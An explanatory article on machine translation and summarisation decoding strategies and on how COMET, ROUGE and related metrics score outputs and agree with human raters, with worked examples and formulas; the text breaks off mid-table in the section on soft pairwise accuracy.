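# COMET and ROUGE as measures of decoding strategies in machine translation and summarisation

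## What is being compared: decoders, human ratings and metric validity

A language model assigns probabilities to possible texts, and a decoding strategy, or decoder, is the procedure that uses those probabilities to pick one. The choice of decoder can affect how well the same model translates. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so most comparisons of decoders rely on automatic scores. In translation the usual score is COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings. In summarisation it is ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a machine-written summary shares with a reference text, usually written by a person. Most of what researchers know about how well these scores agree with human raters comes from comparisons between different systems, and may not apply to two decoders on one model.

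### From probabilities to a text

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes in the input $x$ (say, a sentence to translate) and the tokens written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text $y$ is the product over its steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

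Take the German sentence "Ein Sicherheitsdienst überwacht das Ausgehverbot", in English "A security service monitors the curfew". Suppose a model has written "A security" and now gives "guard" a probability of 0.45, "service" 0.35, "firm" 0.12 and "company" 0.05, while 30,000 other tokens share the last 0.03 equally. (These numbers are invented.)

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step, here "guard", and never revises its choice. Beam search extends several unfinished texts at each step and keeps the few with the highest total probability. With a beam size of two, it keeps both "A security guard" and "A security service". If the most likely next word is "monitors" in both cases, with probability 0.30 after "guard" and 0.60 after "service", the totals are 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135 and 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21. Beam search now ranks the text with "service" first, although greedy decoding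 ruled that word out one step earlier.

Both methods look for the most probable text, which can be a bad one. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) show why with a slightly biased coin in their survey of decoders, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*. If heads has probability 0.51, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is nothing like a typical sequence. Short texts also tend to be more probable, because every further token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Exact search for the most probable translation often returned an empty string. Narrow beam search only roughly approximates exact search but produces much better translations.

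Beam search is used mainly for tasks where the input closely constrains the output. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) distinguish these "directed" tasks, such as translation and summarisation, from open-ended ones such as continuing a story, where beam search produced repetitive loops. Conversational and creative systems have since largely abandoned beam search, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

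Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. A temperature setting $T$ first adjusts the probabilities by raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to one. At $T = 0.5$, "guard" rises from 0.45 to 0.59 and "company" falls below 0.01. At $T = 2$, the combined probability of the 30,000 negligible tokens rises from 3 percent to about 94 percent, and the output would be gibberish. Unlikely tokens can matter even when the temperature is not raised. *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023) shows one step of an English–German translation at which the correct token had a probability of 19.3 percent, while tokens with less than 2 percent each added up to 21.4 percent.

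Two common remedies remove the tail of low-probability tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value $p$. With $p = 0.9$, it keeps "guard", "service" and "firm" and drops "company". *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) introduced epsilon sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.02, it keeps all four words and drops the other 30,000.

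Nucleus sampling can exclude good tokens when the model is confident and admit too many when it is uncertain. After "My name", the language model GPT-2 gave "is" a probability of 0.96, so nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ excludes "was", which is also a good continuation. At an uncertain step in translation, Freitag and colleagues found that nucleus sampling had to include almost 400 tokens to reach a total probability of 0.9. Epsilon sampling excludes too many tokens after a word like "The", which thousands of words can follow, though in translation the source sentence seldom allows so many.

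Another family of decoders samples many candidates and uses a metric to choose among them. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding keeps the candidate most similar on average to the others, and quality estimation (QE) reranking keeps the one that scores highest on a metric that needs no reference.

In one example from the tests in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, MBR decoding chose among 1,024 samples. From epsilon samples it chose "A security guard supervises the curfew". From nucleus samples it chose "A security guard keeps watch over the premises", in which a professional translator marked "premises" as a major error.

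### How people rate translations and summaries

Most public ratings of machine translation come from the yearly campaigns of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). From 2017 its raters used direct assessment (DA), giving each segment (a sentence or short paragraph) a single score from 0 to 100. The score doesn't show what the rater objected to. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that DA scores are still the most plentiful training data for learned metrics.

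In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), expert raters mark each error in a translation and give it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a major error adds 5 points to the score, a minor error adds 1, a minor punctuation error adds 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse gets 25. A segment with one major and two minor errors therefore scores 7, and lower scores are better. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of systems with the power to tell them apart.

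Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise between DA and MQM. Raters mark error spans as major or minor, without categories, and then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their own marks in view. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) shows why the final score is useful with an example in which a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German using a verb that means "to type in". The wrong verb also led to the wrong auxiliary, so the rater marked one mistake in two places. A score based on the number of marks would penalise that mistake twice, whereas the rater gave the sentence an overall score of 70. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs in 2025 and MQM for the other two.

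Raters of summaries usually score several qualities separately, often on a scale from 1 to 5. Coherence is whether the sentences form an ordered whole, consistency is whether the source supports every claim, fluency is whether each sentence reads well, and relevance is whether the summary picks out what matters. A summary can score high on some qualities and low on others. For example, a fluent, well-ordered summary may contain an invented fact.

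Content-unit methods use a checklist instead of an overall impression. Annotators break one or more reference summaries into short statements and check which of them a candidate conveys. For example, "The council closed the bridge on Monday after engineers found cracks" contains three statements, covering the closure, the day and the cracks. A candidate that mentions only the closure and the cracks scores two out of three. The Pyramid method gives more weight to statements that more reference writers included. These scores provide a good deal of information about coverage but little about consistency, because an invented claim matches no item on the list and may not lower the score.

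Raters disagree under all these protocols, largely because they overlook errors. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave professional translators finished MQM annotations to correct, without telling them whose they were. On Chinese–English news, the raters left 81 percent of their own earlier marks unchanged, compared with 62 percent of a colleague's. They also marked new errors in translations they had already annotated, equal to 30 percent of the original number. Before this second pass, two raters comparing the same two translations (better, worse or equal) agreed about 53 percent of the time. After both raters' annotations had been reviewed, agreement rose to about 57 percent, and for English–German it rose from about 57 to 65 percent.

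Human ratings also depend on the raters' time and expertise. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had other annotators repeat the ESA ratings of a set of English–Russian translations. The original raters had spent a median of 34 seconds and marked 0.65 errors per segment, while the new ones spent about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. The original overall ESA scores separated the eight systems into only two statistically distinct groups, and the new scores separated them into six. Hasty ratings miss small differences, such as those often found between decoders.

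Raters also differ in the standards they apply. In the MQM study by Freitag and colleagues, individual raters' average scores on Chinese–English ranged from about 30 percent below the mean to 26 percent above it. The study also included a human translation that linguists had deliberately paraphrased to depart from the source's wording. WMT's raters had ranked it last of ten English–German entries, but the professionals who used MQM ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation system.

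Human evaluations have no ground truth to be checked against, but we can still ask whether repeating a study would give the same result. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) measures this as the probability that every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first study would keep the same order in a repeat.

### Measuring agreement

Agreement between a metric and people has two levels. At the segment level, the test is whether the metric ranks or scores individual outputs as people do. At the system level, one first averages the scores of each system (or decoder) over a test set and then compares the averages. Here is an invented system-level example with four decoders on one model:

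| Decoder | Mean human score (0–100) | Mean metric score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 84 | 0.850 |
| Greedy decoding | 82 | 0.842 |
| Epsilon sampling | 79 | 0.846 |
| Nucleus sampling | 74 | 0.822 |

Four decoders form six pairs. Human ratings and the metric put five of these pairs in the same order and differ on one, greedy decoding against epsilon sampling. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the same order, is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Kendall's correlation τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without ties, τ is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 0.5, the average for random ordering, corresponds to a τ of zero.

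Pearson's correlation also takes the distances into account. With $h_i$ and $m_i$ for the human and metric scores, and bars for their means,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

The high $r$ of 0.90 in the table comes mostly from nucleus sampling, which is clearly worst on both scales. Without that row, $r$ drops to 0.40 and pairwise accuracy to two pairs in three. Lavie and colleagues list the influence of outliers as a weakness of linear correlation, and WMT now relies on ranking measures. At the system level it uses soft pairwise accuracy, which also considers how certain each ordering is.

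Each pair also has a larger effect on accuracy when fewer systems are compared. Kocmi and colleagues compared 13 translations, which form 78 pairs, so one reversed pair changed accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. With four decoders there are only six pairs, and one reversal changes accuracy by 17 points.

System-level agreement is usually far higher than segment-level agreement, even between human raters. When Kocmi and colleagues had professionals repeat an MQM campaign, the Kendall correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.19 on single segments, but the two campaigns ranked 95 percent of system pairs in the same order. Averaging explains most of this difference, because a rater's or metric's random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of segments. Averaging does not remove errors that consistently favour or penalise one system.

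### Validity for a use

A metric's measured agreement with human ratings therefore depends on the outputs used to measure it. A metric is valid for a particular use, such as ranking systems or picking the best of several candidates for one sentence, and for a particular population of outputs. If either changes, the agreement figure may no longer apply.

In the MQM study by Freitag and colleagues, automatic metrics had an average Kendall correlation of 0.64 with the MQM ranking of seven English–German machine systems. When two human translations were added, the average fell to 0.12, because raters placed the human translations clearly ahead and the metrics did not score them that way. An analysis by Lavie and colleagues of translation systems optimised towards metrics shows a smaller effect. The agreement of COMET-22, the widely used 2022 version of COMET, was 0.709 over all systems and 0.770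 over a selected set. For chrF, which counts shared character sequences, the selection made almost no difference.

Decoders run on the same model share its vocabulary, training data and most of its gaps in knowledge, so their outputs tend to differ less in quality than those of separate systems. The outputs also differ systematically in wording, because beam search stays close to the model's most probable wording and sampling strays from it. If a metric rewards probable wording as such, it will favour beam search on every segment, and a larger test set will not remove this bias.

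The English–German results in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* show a similar pattern. Professional translators rated one model's output under beam search and under six variants of MBR decoding, all of which used BLEURT, a learned metric, to choose the output. The researchers also computed BLEU, an older metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference. Among the six MBR variants, BLEU orders 14 of the 15 pairs as the raters did, though some of these pairs are so close that luck must have played a part. It gets all six pairs that involve beam search wrong, because beam search has the highest BLEU of the seven and the worst human rating. BLEU's accuracy over all 21 pairs is 0.67, which doesn't reflect its accuracy on either group of pairs.

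## How ROUGE and COMET compute a score

ROUGE counts the words a text shares with a reference text, which anyone can check by hand on a short example. COMET computes its score using hundreds of millions of parameters, which its developers fitted to past ratings.

### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in *ROUGE: A Package for Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* (2004). The name is short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. ROUGE-N compares n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words, so ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 word pairs. If an n-gram $g$ occurs $C_c(g)$ times in the candidate and $C_r(g)$ times in the reference, the number of matches is

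$$M_n = \sum_g \min\big(C_c(g),\, C_r(g)\big)$$

Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate matches, precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that match, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$R_n = \frac{M_n}{\sum_g C_r(g)}, \qquad P_n = \frac{M_n}{\sum_g C_c(g)}, \qquad F1_n = \frac{2 P_n R_n}{P_n + R_n}$$

The match count for a word is the smaller of its counts in the candidate and the reference. Because of this limit, called clipping, repeating a word more often than the reference does adds no matches.

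Suppose the reference is "the council rejected the new budget". Candidate A is "the council approved the new budget", and candidate B is "councillors voted down the budget plan".

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the council approved the new budget" | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| B: "councillors voted down the budget plan" | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

All three texts have six words, so each candidate's precision, recall and F1 are equal. Candidate A matches five of the six words, including both occurrences of "the", and three of the five word pairs ("the council", "the new" and "new budget"). Candidate B matches only "the" and "budget", and no pairs. Candidate A, the false summary, therefore scores higher than candidate B, the true one, on every measure. Reducing words to their stems, which many ROUGE programs can do, would not raise candidate B's score, because the usual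 stemmer turns "councillors" into "councillor", not "council". Even with clipping, a candidate that repeated "the" six times would get the same ROUGE-1 as candidate B, 0.33.

Lin defined ROUGE-N as recall alone. That was reasonable at the 2004 Document Understanding Conference, an evaluation campaign in which summaries had a fixed length limit, but without a limit a longer candidate has more chances to match. Suppose the reference is "the council rejected the new budget". The candidate "the council rejected the new budget on Monday after a long debate" has a ROUGE-1 recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.5, while "the council rejected" has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1.0. Both have an F1 of 0.67. Decoders on the same model often differ in how much they write, so length can decide a ROUGE comparison that uses only recall or precision. F1 reduces this effect but still penalises a candidate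 for being much longer or shorter than the reference.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference $r$ of $m$ words and a candidate $c$ of $n$ words,

$$R_L = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(r,c)}{m}, \qquad P_L = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(r,c)}{n}, \qquad F_L = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R_L P_L}{R_L + \beta^2 P_L}$$

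With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary F1, and with a very large $\beta$ it reduces to recall. The LCS of the reference and candidate A is "the council the new budget", five words out of six.

Lin illustrated the advantage of ROUGE-L over ROUGE-2 with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2 score, since each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.50, because only the first has "police" before "the gunman", as in the reference.

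For summaries of several sentences, Lin defined another version, which compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence separately. It then counts the reference words that appear in at least one of the common subsequences. If $r_i$ are the reference sentences and $c_j$ the candidate sentences, recall is

$$R_L^{\text{summary}} = \frac{\sum_i \big|\bigcup_j \mathrm{LCS}(r_i, c_j)\big|}{m}$$

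and precision has the same numerator divided by $n$. Take the two-sentence candidate "New budget fails. Council rejected plan." Its first sentence shares "new budget" with the reference about the council, and its second shares "council rejected", so the summary version counts four words of six, or 0.67. The sentence version, applied to the whole candidate as one string, finds only two words in the same order and gives 0.33. A paper that reports "ROUGE-L" without naming the version therefore leaves open what order it required of the sentences.

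### Several references

Good summaries of the same text can choose different facts and different words, so Lin allowed for more than one reference. If the example had "councillors voted down the budget" as a second reference, candidate B would match all of that reference's five words, a recall of 1.0, and candidate A would match two, a recall of 0.40.

ROUGE can combine the references in several ways. Lin's basic formula adds up the matches with all references and divides by the total number of n-grams in them. Both candidates have seven matches out of eleven, so they tie at 0.64. Lin also proposed scoring a candidate against each reference and keeping the highest score, which gives 0.83 for candidate A and 1.0 for candidate B. The original software used jackknifing, which leaves out each reference in turn, takes the best score against the rest, and averages the results. Lin did this to compare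 systems with the people who wrote the references, because a person's summary can only be scored against the other people's. With two references, jackknifing gives the average of the two scores, here 0.62 for candidate A and 0.67 for candidate B.

So the false summary scores clearly higher with one reference, and the same or lower with two. Many summarisation test sets, including the widely used CNN/DailyMail collection of news articles, have only one reference per document.

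### The COMET estimator

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) presented a framework for training metrics, and many COMET models now exist. Unbabel, the translation company where they worked, still maintains the software. COMET-22 descends from a design they called the estimator.

The estimator starts with a multilingual encoder, a network that turns each token of a text into a vector (a list of numbers). The 2020 models used the base version of XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), which was trained to fill in hidden tokens in text from 100 languages. The encoder processes the source, candidate and reference separately. Each of its layers produces a vector for every token, and different layers capture different linguistic information, so the estimator takes a weighted average over the layers, using weights learned in training. It then averages the token vectors within each text to get one 768-number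 vector for the source ($s$), one for the candidate ($h$, for "hypothesis") and one for the reference ($r$).

The next step compares the candidate with the other two texts, position by position, through products and absolute differences:

$$x = [\,h;\; r;\; h \odot s;\; h \odot r;\; |h-s|;\; |h-r|\,]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors element by element, and the semicolons join everything into one list. If the vectors had only two numbers each, say $h = (0.8, 0.1)$ and $r = (0.7, -0.3)$, the products would be $(0.56, -0.03)$ and the differences $(0.1, 0.4)$, which are larger where the vectors disagree more. The full list has 4,608 numbers, and a feed-forward network (a few layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear function) turns it into a single score.

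The list does not include the source vector itself. In a trial, adding it improved agreement with human judgements in only 8 of 18 language pairs, and raised Kendall's τ in those eight by an average of 0.0009. The researchers suspected that XLM-R's vectors for different languages are not aligned well enough, and that the most important information comes from the reference. The source still contributes through the product and the difference. Rei and colleagues trained a related model with and without the source, using only translations out of English. Including the source raised τ by 0.024 to 0.051 for further translations out of English, and by 0.107 to 0.155 for translations into English.

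Training adjusts the network until its predictions $\hat y_i$ come close to the human scores $y_i$ for a large set of translations. It minimises the mean squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \hat y_i)^2$$

During the first pass through the data, the encoder stays fixed and only the new feed-forward network is trained. After that the encoder is trained too, but more slowly, so that it keeps what it learned from ordinary text.

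COMET is trained to minimise squared error, so its score estimates the average rating that similar translations received in the training data. If raters gave 60, 70 and 95 to three translations with nearly identical vectors, the single prediction with the lowest squared error would be the mean rating, 75. Any feature that accompanied high ratings in the training data can therefore raise the score, whether or not it made those translations better.

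The 2020 paper already presented three COMET models, each producing a different kind of score. One estimator was trained on 173,000 translations in information technology and life sciences and predicted how much of a translation an editor would have to change. Another was trained on MQM scores for 12,000 customer-support messages. The third model was trained on pairs of translations that WMT's raters had scored differently. Training moved the vector of the better translation closer to those of the source and the reference, and the model computed its score from these distances instead of predicting a rating. The company's entry for the following WMT campaign, described in *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020), again used estimators that passed XLM-R's vectors through a feed-forward network.

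### COMET-22 and its scale

Two metrics are called COMET-22. *COMET-22* (Rei, de Souza and colleagues, 2022) describes the one entered in that year's WMT campaign, which combined models including an estimator trained on direct assessment (DA) scores and another network, trained on MQM annotations, that also labelled each word as good or bad. The final score was a weighted average of five numbers, with weights tuned separately for three language pairs. Here, "COMET-22" means the other metric, wmt22-comet-da, which is a single estimator. It is the model most people now run, and Unbabel (2023) made it the default in version 2.0 of its software.

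In the original results on news translations from 2021, the combination put 74 percent of system pairs in the same order as MQM raters did. Its DA estimator alone, which matches the description of the released model, did so for 63 percent.

According to the documentation for Unbabel's *COMET* software, the released model builds on XLM-R and was trained on DA scores from the WMT campaigns of 2017 to 2020. Lavie and colleagues instead report that the data end in 2019 and include MLQE-PE, a separate collection of rated translations. They also specify the large version of XLM-R. Either way, each training example consists of a source sentence, a machine translation, a reference and a human score.

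The human scores need some processing first, because an 80 from a strict rater indicates higher quality than an 80 from a lenient one. The usual method is to convert each score to a z-score by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rater's scores vary. If a strict rater averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20, a score of 80 becomes $(80-60)/20 = 1$. A score of 90 from a lenient rater with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 10 also becomes 1.

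Z-scores have no fixed limits, and COMET models from before 2022 could give scores below 0 or above 1. Newer models use a scale from 0 to 1. For *xCOMET*, a later model in the family, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) rescaled their data so that 0 was the average z-score of translations that every rater had given 0, and 1 was the average z-score of translations that every rater had given 100. If those averages were −2 and 1 (invented numbers), a translation of average quality, with a z-score of 0, would score 0.67, which does not mean that raters gave it 67 out of 100.

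The bottom of the COMET scale is hardly used in practice. Unbabel's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a score near 0 as indicating a translation "no better than random chance", whereas Zouhar and colleagues found that unrelated but fluent sentences averaged between 0.33 and 0.43. Working translation systems therefore score above much of the scale, and differences between decoders must appear in a narrow band near the top.

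The score for a whole system or decoder is the arithmetic mean of its segment scores, so a three-word heading counts as much as a long paragraph. The documentation of eole-nlp's *wmt22-comet-da-eole*, a conversion of the model for another toolkit, also specifies this mean. Averaging can hide rare but severe errors. If a decoder's errors lower the score of one segment in a hundred from 0.85 to 0.35, the average drops by only 0.005. Slightly clumsier wording in every segment could lower another decoder's average by the same amount, and a reader who saw only the averages could not tell the two cases apart.

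### COMETKiwi and xCOMET

COMETKiwi is a quality estimation metric, which scores a translation against the source, without a reference translation. *COMETKIWI* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) joins the source and the candidate into one input and encodes them together. This lets the network relate individual words of the candidate to individual words of the source, whereas the COMET estimator compares the texts only after averaging each into a single vector. A small feed-forward network then computes the score from the vector of a marker at the start of the input.

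Like the COMET-22 paper, the CometKiwi paper describes a contest entry that combined several models, six for DA scores and eleven for MQM. The researchers first trained the models on 657,000 rated translations in 24 language pairs. They included references in the input at that stage to give the models more varied examples, and left references out of the later training. The released model, wmt22-cometkiwi-da, was trained on DA scores and the MLQE-PE collection, and it gives scores from 0 to 1. Unbabel has since published larger versions with 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters.

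xCOMET gives a score and also marks the errors it finds. It encodes the candidate jointly with the source, with the reference, and with both, in three separate passes. Each pass produces an overall score and, for every token of the candidate, probabilities that it is correct or belongs to a minor, major or critical error. The program averages these probabilities over the three passes and joins neighbouring error tokens into spans. It then adds up the errors with the usual MQM weights, plus 10 for each critical error, and converts the total $e$ into a score between 0 and 1:

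$$\hat y_{\text{MQM}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{25 - e}{25}\right)$$

A translation with one major and two minor errors has $e = 7$ and gets 0.72. The final score is a weighted sum:

$$\hat y = \tfrac{1}{9}\,\hat y_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\hat y_{\text{reference}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\hat y_{\text{both}} + \tfrac{2}{9}\,\hat y_{\text{MQM}}$$

If the three passes gave 0.90, 0.84 and 0.87, the result would be 0.10 + 0.28 + 0.29 + 0.16 = 0.83. The reference strongly influences this number because two thirds of the weight is on passes that include it.

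Guerreiro and colleagues trained xCOMET in three phases, on about a million DA scores and then on 176,000 MQM examples. Serious errors are rare in such data, so they added artificial ones, for example by replacing a translation with a random sentence or repeating a phrase up to ten times. They also included an existing collection of translations with planted errors. The training data therefore contain some of the faults that researchers use to test metrics.

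The marked spans make a score easier to question, because they show readers where to look for errors even when the score is high. In an example from Unbabel's documentation, a Portuguese customer asks whether something can be delivered within 10 to 15 minutes. xCOMET scores the translation "Can you send it for 10 to 15 minutes?" at 0.96 and marks "you send it for" as a minor error. Many raters would consider it a major error, because the translation turns a delivery time into a duration.

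### Other metrics in use

Several other metrics appear in comparisons of decoders, and they differ mainly in what they compare and whether they learned from ratings.

- BLEU, the oldest, measures the precision of the candidate's n-grams, usually from one to four words long, and penalises output that is shorter than the reference.
- chrF compares sequences of up to six characters, so it gives partial credit for a different ending of the same word.
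- BERTScore pairs each token with the one in the other text whose vector is most similar, and computes precision, recall and F1 from these similarities without any training on ratings.
- BLEURT is a language model fine-tuned on human ratings that takes the candidate and the reference but not the source.
- MetricX is Google's family of learned metrics, and the version that Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe adapts the language model Gemma 3 to predict either MQM or ESA scores.

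BERTScore would improve on ROUGE in the council example by giving some credit for matching "voted down" with "rejected". But words that occur in similar contexts, as "approved" and "rejected" do, tend to have similar vectors, so the false summary could still score higher than the true one.

### Why scores from different models are not comparable

COMET is a family of models, though people often write "the COMET score" as if there were only one. Even the models trained on WMT ratings differ in their inputs, training data and scale.

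| Model | Input besides the candidate | Human ratings used in training | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| wmt20-comet-da | source and reference | DA | z-scores, no fixed limits |
| COMET-22 (wmt22-comet-da) | source and reference | DA | 0 to 1 |
| COMETKiwi (wmt22-cometkiwi-da) | source | DA | 0 to 1 |
| xCOMET | source, reference or both | DA and MQM | 0 to 1 |
| MetricX-25 | source, with or without a reference | DA and MQM | ESA scale, or MQM points |

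Lower is better on the MQM scale, so a reader who mistakes a MetricX score for a COMET score could rank two decoders in the wrong order. Juraska and colleagues specify in the model's input which type of score to predict, so it can score the same translation on either scale.

Scores from two COMET models are not comparable either, even if both range from 0 to 1. Zouhar and colleagues scored one commercial system's 2023 output with two such models. COMET-22 gave it 0.862 for English–Chinese and 0.803 for Chinese–English, a difference of almost 0.06, while COMETKiwi gave it 0.791 and 0.787. The gap in the COMET-22 scores does not necessarily mean that the system was much better at translating into Chinese, because the human ratings that a model learned from also vary by language pair, for reasons that have little to do with the system being scored. In WMT's data up to 2023, the average DA score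 was 0.91 of the maximum for Hindi–Bengali and 0.51 for German–Czech. A model trained on such data learns that some language pairs usually get higher scores.

Retraining COMET-22 on altered data and scoring the same test translations confirmed this. Removing the lowest-rated quarter of English–German translations from the training data raised the average English–German test score from 0.770 to 0.790. Removing the lowest-rated quarter of English–Chinese translations raised the English–Chinese average to 0.789 and also raised the English–German average to 0.783.

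In another experiment, they put the year of the WMT campaign in front of every translation in the training data, where average ratings had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021. They then scored one fixed set of translations under different year labels. The average score was 0.737 with "2019" in front and 0.749 with "2021". The label had no bearing on quality, but the later year had come with higher ratings in the training data. Real translations carry no such labels, but their subject, style or typical phrasing could have a similar effect.

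Some of these biases matter little when the same model scores two decoders' translations of the same test set. The language pair, source sentences and references are identical, so a bias that depends only on these should affect both average scores in much the same way. A bias towards certain wording does not cancel out, because the two sets of translations are worded differently.

### What each design can and cannot register

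ROUGE measures how well a summary's words match the reference. It does not take the source document as input, so it cannot measure whether the summary is true. A candidate summary scores higher if it invents a detail that appears in the reference but not in the article. If it includes a true and important fact that the reference omits, it gets no credit for that fact and its precision falls.

ROUGE also treats every mismatch alike. "The council vetoed the new budget" gets the same three scores as candidate A, although it gives the right outcome and candidate A gives the opposite. How much word order matters depends on the variant. "The budget rejected the new council" is nonsense, but it scores a perfect 1.0 on ROUGE-1, 0.40 on ROUGE-2 and 0.67 on ROUGE-L. These limits follow from the formulas and make ROUGE's bias between decoders fairly predictable. It favours whichever decoder produces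 wording closer to the reference.

COMET has no such rule about wording. If the council sentences were translations, the network could in principle give "voted down" full credit and penalise "approved", since its training data contain rated examples of both paraphrases and mistranslations. Whether it does so for a given sentence has to be tested. Small errors, such as a wrong name or number, are easy to miss because the estimator works from vectors averaged over the whole sentence. Rei and colleagues suspected in 2022 that metrics with access to a reference also rely on shared words and so miss some serious errors. In their tests, the source-only version caught these errors more often.

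COMET-22 also accepts only one reference. Zouhar and colleagues tried three ways to use more, including taking the highest or the average score over the references, and none was consistently best across eleven sets of human ratings. The standard model also scores each segment without the surrounding text. In an example from Unbabel's documentation, one speaker mentions pies made from apples and the other replies, "Oh, they do look delicious." The French translation of "they" must be the feminine "elles", since the words for pies and apples are both feminine, but this isn't clear from the reply alone. Unbabel offers an extension that adds the preceding text.

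COMET-22's most important limitation for comparing decoders comes from the ratings it was trained on. These ratings cover the output of systems that took part in WMT several years ago. Most of those systems would have used beam search, the standard method in translation at the time, so the training data probably contained few sampled translations or translations chosen by a metric. The ratings also reflect the preferences of WMT's raters, who ranked the deliberately paraphrased human translation much lower than professionals did. A model that predicted such ratings perfectly would give a decoder lower scores for moving away from the source's wording, even where a professional translator would find no fault.

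## Agreement between COMET and human raters in translation

The largest body of evidence on COMET comes from WMT, which has evaluated translation metrics every year since 2008. Up to 2024, COMET agreed with human raters much better than BLEU and chrF did. In 2025 and 2026, chrF identified the better of two translation systems more accurately than COMET-22 did. The best LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to rate a translation, were more accurate than both.

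### How WMT tests metrics

WMT's metrics evaluation reuses material from its translation contest. Research groups and companies translate the same source texts, and human raters score part of the output. Metric developers receive the sources, the translations and usually the references, and return a score for every segment before the ratings are available. The organisers then measure how closely each metric's scores agree with the ratings. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) describes this as agreement "across a fixed pool of translation systems".

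*TQLite* (2026) reports that the 2022 test set had about 2,000 sentences in each of three language pairs, with translations from 54 human and machine systems, giving 106,758 segments to score. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics on about 20 systems per language pair. To save effort, raters were shown only the half of the source texts on which the systems' translations differed most. This selection makes the ratings more informative about which system is better, but the rated texts are not typical.

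Organisers also leave out some systems. In 2024, one English–German system had an average MQM score of 13.46 (lower is better), and the next worst had 5.07. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) excluded it from the calculation as an outlier. Almost any metric would rank such a system below the others, so including it would have made all the metrics look better.

Recent evaluations include "sentinel" metrics, which deliberately omit necessary information to show how well a metric can do without comparing the translation with the source. Sentinel-src takes only the source as input, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score. Sentinel-cand takes only the translation, so it cannot check whether the translation matches the source.

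### Soft pairwise accuracy

Plain pairwise accuracy counts a metric's ordering of each pair of systems as right or wrong. If raters can barely separate two systems, the order they give is partly luck, and so is whether the metric matches it. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) instead compares how certain the metric's ordering is with how certain the raters' ordering is.

For systems A and B, the calculation starts with a permutation test on the human ratings. The test swaps the two systems' ratings on randomly chosen segments, recomputes the difference between their averages, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which A's lead is at least as large as in the real data. A value near 0 means that A is clearly better, a value near 1 that B is clearly better, and a value near 0.5 that the ratings do not separate them. The same test on the metric's scores gives a second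 p-value. With $p^h_{ij}$ and $p^m_{ij}$ for the human and metric p-values of systems $i$ and $j$, and $N$ systems in all,

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \Big(1 - \big|p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\big|\Big)$$

Here are four invented pairs:

| Human ratings | Metric | Human p | Metric p | Plain accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clearly better | A clearly better | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.98 |
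| A ahead by a hair | A clearly better | 0.45 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.57 |
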